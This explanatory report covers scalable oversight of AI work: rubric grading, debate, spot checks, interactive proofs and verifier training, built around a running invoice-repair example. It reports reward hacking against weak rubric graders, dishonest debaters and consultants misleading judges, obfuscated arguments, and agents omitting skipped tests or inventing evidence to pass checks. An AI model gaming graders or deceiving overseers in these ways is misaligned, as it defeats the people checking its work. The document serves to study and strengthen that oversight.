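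Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics help models judge answers. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a worse version of each, and asked models of different sizes to score both from 1 to 10. Models of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric written for that question, and the smallest models improved most. This resembles Maurer's finding that people without expertise can rate as well as experts if they have an anchored scale. However, the researchers edited the worse answers deliberately, and faults in ordinary answers may be harder to spot.

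They also used rubrics to train models. HealthBench is a test made up of 5,000 medical conversations, and doctors wrote scoring criteria for each one. The researchers trained versions of a small model on some of these conversations, using different ways to reward its answers, and tested the versions on 1,000 others.

| How the grader scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
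| From 1 to 10, against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| With a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| With a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer was barely better than a reference answer with no rubric. In other experiments, generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than criteria written for the specific question, because the generic ones missed what the question required. A general instruction to "be checkable" would probably have the same weakness in the invoice case.

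In these experiments, having the grader read all the criteria and then give one overall score worked better than adding up fixed weights, although a fixed sum makes it easier to see why an answer lost marks. The experiments didn't test an anchored scale, because the numbers from 1 to 10 had no descriptions. The results support giving a grader specific criteria, but can't show whether a checklist or a set of described levels is better.

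Rubrics can also work alongside automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes work in which models trained with both did better than models trained with either alone. In the invoice case, a program could compare the reported number of failures with the log, and a judge could decide whether the agent's explanation of a failure fits the results.

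*Open Rubric System* (2026) replaces fixed scoring of single answers with criteria adapted to each pair of answers. That suits training, where a model usually writes several answers to the same question. It is less useful to a developer with only one report, and even the better of two reports may be too vague to check.

### Answers written to satisfy the rubric

HealthBench scores also come from a rubric, so a model could improve its score by learning what earns points on rubrics without giving better medical advice. GPT-4o-mini graded Gunjal's models both in training and on the final test. But on a multiple-choice science test, the rubric-trained models scored up to 7% higher than models trained with plain 1–10 scores, which suggests that some of the gain was real.

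Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one in others. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

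The panel was a reasonable substitute for experts. Its members agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as closely as experts agree with each other, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1. This measure is the average of two F1 scores, which the previous section explains, one for the criteria that the experts marked as met and one for those they marked as unmet.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. During training, the model learned to produce answers that this grader wrongly accepted, even though a developer might have considered the first figure good enough. The researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met at each stage and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% early in training to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in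 science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The weak grader's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its improvement. A developer who measures a grader's agreement with experts only before training can therefore badly overestimate how reliable the grader will be afterwards.

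Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the graders' mistakes into three groups. The stronger grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but its mistakes were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. The invoice examples are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires the numbers of passes and failures, but the report gives only the passes |
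| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The report mentions a test run, and the grader assumes it took place after the last edit |
| Accepting something on the same topic | 29.4% | The criterion requires the date on a particular invoice, but the report discusses invoice dates in general |

A designer can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria. For example, "states how many tests passed" and "states how many tests failed" are harder to misapply as separate criteria than as one criterion that requires both.

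Better graders solve only part of the problem, because the rubric may omit something important. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

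The rubrics' content may explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers found a correlation between these changes but did not test whether different weights would prevent them. They also trained each version only once, and the judges that preferred the untrained model were AI models.

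Some students in the interviews treated follow-up questions as hints about what the interviewer wanted, and an agent could treat a rubric the same way. An agent that learns a rubric for test reports could name a log, list a version number and add a caveat to every claim, but fill the rest of the report with doubtful explanations. Developers should therefore deduct marks for false claims that the rubric didn't ask for, and check a sample of reports without the rubric.

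The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, though the grader's scores kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect requirements missing from the rubric.

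### Scoring evidence instead of tone

A judge with a rubric can still respond to how an answer sounds. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, prepared two answers to each of 100 job interview questions. Both had the same content, but one included hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven language models scored the answers with a five-point rubric.

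All seven models gave the confident answers higher scores. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, apparently by dividing the difference by the lower average. The models were fairly small and the interviews were all for software jobs, so the gap may differ for current models or other questions.

The models' explanations often read as if the content had differed. Llama 70B's explanations included praise for clarity in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. They also credited far more of the confident applicants with technical understanding, although the hedged answers contained the same technical information. A judge's written explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge scored the content. The researchers tried three ways of reducing the bias, with mixed success.

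In the factual tests described in the previous section, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a judge with no other evidence could reasonably trust them less. But a developer with a test log can look up the result, so "I think two tests failed, as line 212 of the log shows" is more useful than "Two tests definitely failed" because it gives the line to check.

Anchors can help if they describe evidence that the judge has to find in the answer. An anchor such as "Communicates the results clearly and convincingly" may lead the judge to reward confidence, while tone is much less likely to affect the score under "Gives the number of failed tests and the line of the log that records it". The judge should also copy out the words that meet the description before giving a score, so that the developer can see what the score is based on. As Kharchenko's experiment suggests, developers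 can test whether this works by rewriting a set of reports in a confident and a hesitant tone, keeping the facts the same, and seeing whether the judge's scores change.

### A scale for the invoice report

The following scale rates one claim at a time. As Paul and colleagues recommend, every level describes the same feature, in this case how easily a developer could show the claim to be false.

| Score | Description | Example |
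|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report omits the point, or no particular result would contradict the claim | "The program is in good shape." |
| 2 | Only an extreme result would contradict the claim | "Most of the tests passed." |
| 3 | Any different result would contradict the claim, but the report does not give the location of the evidence | "I ran 40 tests after my last edit, and 38 passed." |
| 4 | The claim meets the description for 3, and the report also names the record that contains the evidence | The same claim, with "The results are in the test log." |
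| 5 | The claim meets the description for 3, and the report also gives the exact place in the record | The same claim, with "The results are on line 212 of the test log." |

Suppose two agents repair the billing program. The first reports:

"I have thoroughly tested the repair, and the billing program is now in excellent shape."

The second reports:

"I think the repair works, but I could be wrong. After my last edit I ran 40 of the 52 tests, and 38 passed and 2 failed (line 212 of the test log). I also created an invoice on 31 January, and it seems to show the right date, 31 January. It should be in the folder of test invoices."

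The developer scores what each report contains about the tests and about the date on month-end invoices.

| Point | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after the last edit | 2 | 5 |
| Date on month-end invoices | 1 | 4 |

The first agent's claim about testing would be false only if the log showed little or no testing, so it gets a 2. Its report doesn't mention the date, and "excellent shape" could fit almost any result. The second agent hedges, but that doesn't lower its scores. It gets a 5 for giving exact numbers and the line that records them. Its claim about the date gets a 4 because the developer knows which folder to open but not which invoice.

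The developer should keep the two scores separate. A report with a 5 for the tests and a 1 for the date would average 3, which would hide that the agent had left out what the customer complained about.

A high score means that a claim is easy to check, not that it is true or that the work is good. "I ran no tests after my last edit, as the log shows from line 180 to the end" gets a 5. A false claim that cites an exact line number also gets a 5 until someone checks the log. If the developer uses the scores to train an agent, a claim should get its score only when the evidence supports it, because otherwise the agent can learn to invent line numbers.

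Before a team uses the scale widely, two developers could independently score the same 50 reports. If they disagree about an example, they should rewrite or replace it, as Smith and Kendall's method requires. The trial should include reports with one detail missing, such as the number of failures or the time of the test run, because Mahmoud's graders overlooked those gaps most often.

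## How a weaker judge can use checkable claims

Suppose the coding agent makes 20 checkable claims about its repair and 3 are false. If the developer checks 5 at random and makes no mistakes, the probability of finding at least one false claim is .60. Checking 10 raises it to .89.

In general, suppose a report contains N claims, F of them false. A developer who checks n different claims at random finds at least one false claim with probability:

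1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 of the 20 claims, and 6,188 of those choices contain only true claims. The developer therefore misses all three false claims with probability 6,188 / 15,504, or .40.

Passing a spot check is only moderate evidence that a report is true. If half of an agent's reports contain 3 false claims out of 20 and the other half contain none, about 29% of the reports that pass a check of five claims will still contain false ones. Checking ten claims lowers that share to about 10%.

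### Errors, importance and omissions

The formula assumes that the developer never makes a mistake. If the developer recognises only 80% of the false claims they check, the probability of catching a false claim falls from .60 to .50 with five checks and from .89 to .80 with ten.

The formula also gives every false claim equal weight. An error about how long the tests took may do no harm, but a false claim about the date on month-end invoices defeats the purpose of the repair. Five random checks would include that claim only a quarter of the time. The developer could instead always check the two most important claims and choose three more at random from the other 18. That guarantees a check of the invoice date, but if all three false claims are minor, the probability of finding any of them drops from .60 to .44.

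Sampling claims from a report can never reveal what the agent left out. If the agent doesn't mention the 12 tests it skipped, the developer could instead choose 5 of the project's 52 tests at random and look for each in the log. The five would include at least one skipped test about 75% of the time. This works because the agent did not write the list of tests. In the conference example that Zhang and colleagues use, the organiser likewise writes the full list of requirements before questioning the model, so the model's answers can't change what the organiser checks.

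### One adviser or two opponents

A judge who can't read the evidence, or doesn't know which part of it matters, needs help before checking anything. Researchers have compared two ways AI models can help. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge chooses between them. Debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

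*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested this with people in every role. Judges answered difficult questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Each consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

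In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5%, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain these failures. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the passage that the other side leaves out. Debate therefore gives the judge some protection against omissions, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed important evidence.

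When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already given, and it was bad at defending wrong answers, which made a dishonest consultant easy to spot.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on questions from the same collection. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked the exact matches as verified.

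| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. A developer who rewards a lone agent for writing convincing reports could therefore trust more false reports.

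People judged equally accurately whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges became less accurate when they could. Quotations mattered more. With a model as judge, accuracy was lowest when the experts could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Liars benefited most from arguing in their own words, because the judge couldn't check what they said. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story.

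*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence from the story.

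Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that is usually right. When Kenton's team let the models choose which answer to defend, wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate then had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, because judges also rejected more right answers.

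### A critic whose objections the judge can check

A developer can see the code and the test log, unlike a judge who can't read the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, studied this kind of case, where the judge can see both the problem and the solution. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, a second copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

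The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. They scored the judge's labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also read a sample of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
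|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. Since the better critics and the judges who tested their claims were in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

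Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions because the critic often gave them something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail. In the invoice case, a critic might object that the repaired code prints the wrong date on 29 February. The developer can create that invoice and check the date. If the critic said only "I have doubts about the date function", the developer would have to choose between two opinions.

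One critique was nearly as useful as a whole debate. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions in the successful pairings. A developer could save money by asking for one independent critique and checking its objections. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same improvement in the one successful pairing where the researchers tried it.

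The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The three pairings that succeeded were also the most capable, and a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers measured the accuracy of the labels but did not train a model on them. They hope the method will extend to research plans and other work without a simple test of correctness, but they have not yet tested it there.

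### How many checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues, writing in September 2026, asked how many passed checks would justify accepting a model's claim. They treat the questioning as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Two numbers describe each round. Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. If a bungled check always passes, a false claim gets through a round with probability at most:

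1 − c × (1 − q)

In one of their examples, a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person repeating the whole multiplication would get it right only 93.8% of the time, and so might accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. An easier test uses randomly chosen numbers and catches a wrong result at least half the time. If a person carries out this test correctly about 99% of the time, a wrong result has about a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance of passing all five rounds if the test is repeated five times.

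A correct result must also pass all five rounds, so the guaranteed chance of accepting it falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. Dividing the work is still worthwhile here because each small test is much easier than the full multiplication. The reliabilities are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how well people carry out such checks.

Random checking takes many more checks when each one covers only a small part of the answer. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks each one correctly 90% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with a single conflict below 5%, the organiser would need more than 300 passed random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict only about 1% of the time, if the organiser's errors are independent.

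Follow-up questions make both numbers harder to justify, because the limits have to hold whatever the model has said so far. A random choice from the full list has a known chance of landing on a conflict. An organiser who follows up whatever stands out in the model's last answer no longer has that known chance, because a dishonest model can steer the questions towards parts of the schedule without conflicts. It can also present accurate records in a confusing order, which makes mistakes more likely and lowers c.

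Zhang and colleagues address steering by giving every round a fixed probability of being a random check from the full list. The organiser can use the other rounds to pursue suspicions. If that probability is one half, each passed round counts for about half as much, so the organiser needs about twice as many.

They also simulated conversations in which a model acted as judge with no prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. But questioning helps little if the judge can't tell good replies from bad ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25.0% of its right ones.

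### What rewinding can prove

The theory of debate assumes that one model argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan and colleagues, October 2026) removes this assumption for some tasks by returning the model to a saved state between questions.

Suppose a model must collect yes-or-no judgements from 1,000 experts and report the majority answer, and 800 of the experts would say yes. If the model reports a majority for no, at least 300 of the judgements it relies on must be false. A judge who asks ten randomly chosen experts what they think would have less than a 3% chance of missing every false judgement.

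A dishonest model could try to avoid detection by changing its list of judgements to suit each question. To prevent this, the judge rewinds the model before each question to the point just after it settled on its list. The model can then cheat no more than if it had written down the whole list in advance. It also encodes its working so that errors show up in many places, which lets the judge detect them by reading only a small part.

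Guan and colleagues prove that a dishonest model, however powerful, can make the judge accept a wrong result with probability at most one third. Five independent runs reduce this limit to 1 in 243. The number of expert judgements the judge needs depends on the share of judgements that would have to be false to change the result, and hardly at all on the size of the task. In a test with votes on handwritten digits, the judge typically consulted 74 to 80 votes, whether the task involved 256 votes or 67 million. The researchers concede that the judge could have found a simple majority without the model by sampling about as many votes. Their method is meant for tasks that process the votes further.

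The proof requires a model with no memory outside the saved state and a robust result, meaning one that a small share of false judgements can't change. "All 52 tests pass" is not robust, because a single failure makes it false. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, and would not help the developer find one wrong test result. Someone also has to write the task as an explicit computation.

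### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. A small model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The strong model learned to write correct solutions that the small model accepted and, in a second role, wrong solutions that fooled it. The wrong solutions made the small model's next round of training harder. Zhang and colleagues report that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

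This training needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell which solutions to reward. If the small model stops improving, the strong one may learn to write solutions that only look clear, much as the medical model learned to score well with its weak rubric grader.

Later work has tried to avoid that risk by fixing the checking procedure in advance. Amit and colleagues (2025) trained "self-proving models", which give an answer and then have to prove to a hand-written verifier that it is correct. Whatever the model, this verifier has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer. But the method works only for problems that already have such a verifier, and a billing program usually doesn't have one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a model to debate by having it practise against copies of itself, and found that judges became more accurate. Confession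 training leaves the solution as it is and rewards an honest report about it.

### Judges who already expect an answer

The judges in the story experiments usually had no opinion before the arguments began, but a developer who has relied on an agent for months probably expects its next report to be true. People tend to notice and favour evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

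Recchia and colleagues studied this with people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could talk to a model that had been right on three of the four. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's original answers.

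Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Kenton's team found something similar with models as judges. A developer mainly worried about false reports may value accuracy on such questions more than overall accuracy.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. By the end, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Paying some of them for each correct answer did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer.

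In the invoice case, a developer might confirm that the agent edited the date function and ran 40 tests, 38 of which passed. Each confirmation makes the report seem more trustworthy, but none shows that the invoices now have the right date.

Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to help a non-expert. An automatic version, which split the answers into claims and searched the web for each, did no better than asking a model directly. Checking many claims is not enough if the answer depends on other claims.

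Recchia's team also reanalysed the factual questions from Anthropic's 2022 trial, in which people with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant alone and people without it. Participants who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the assistant's when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

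Debate may reduce the problem for judges with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

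A developer could also make the most important observation before reading the agent's report, so that the report can't influence what they expect to see. In the invoice case, they would create an invoice dated 31 January and write down the date it shows. None of these experiments tested this precaution, but it takes only a minute.

### Work that resists cheap checks

Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements from their guarantees because these have no agreed standard of correctness.

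Other faults are visible only in the whole. An experiment can have accurate measurements and correct calculations but still compare two groups that differed from the start. Each section of a long document can make sense on its own but contradict another section. Dividing an argument among several judges can therefore miss these faults. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some of the faults, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

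A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so long and complicated that the opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge then sees a detailed case met with only a vague objection.

Claims about everything a program might do are difficult to check for another reason. No number of sample invoices can show that the billing program will always print the right date. A mathematical proof that a computer can check sometimes settles such a claim, and a judge who couldn't have written the proof may still be able to check it with little effort. But the developer still has to read what the proof establishes, because a valid proof that every invoice shows the last day of the month wouldn't help a customer whose invoice should say the 15th.
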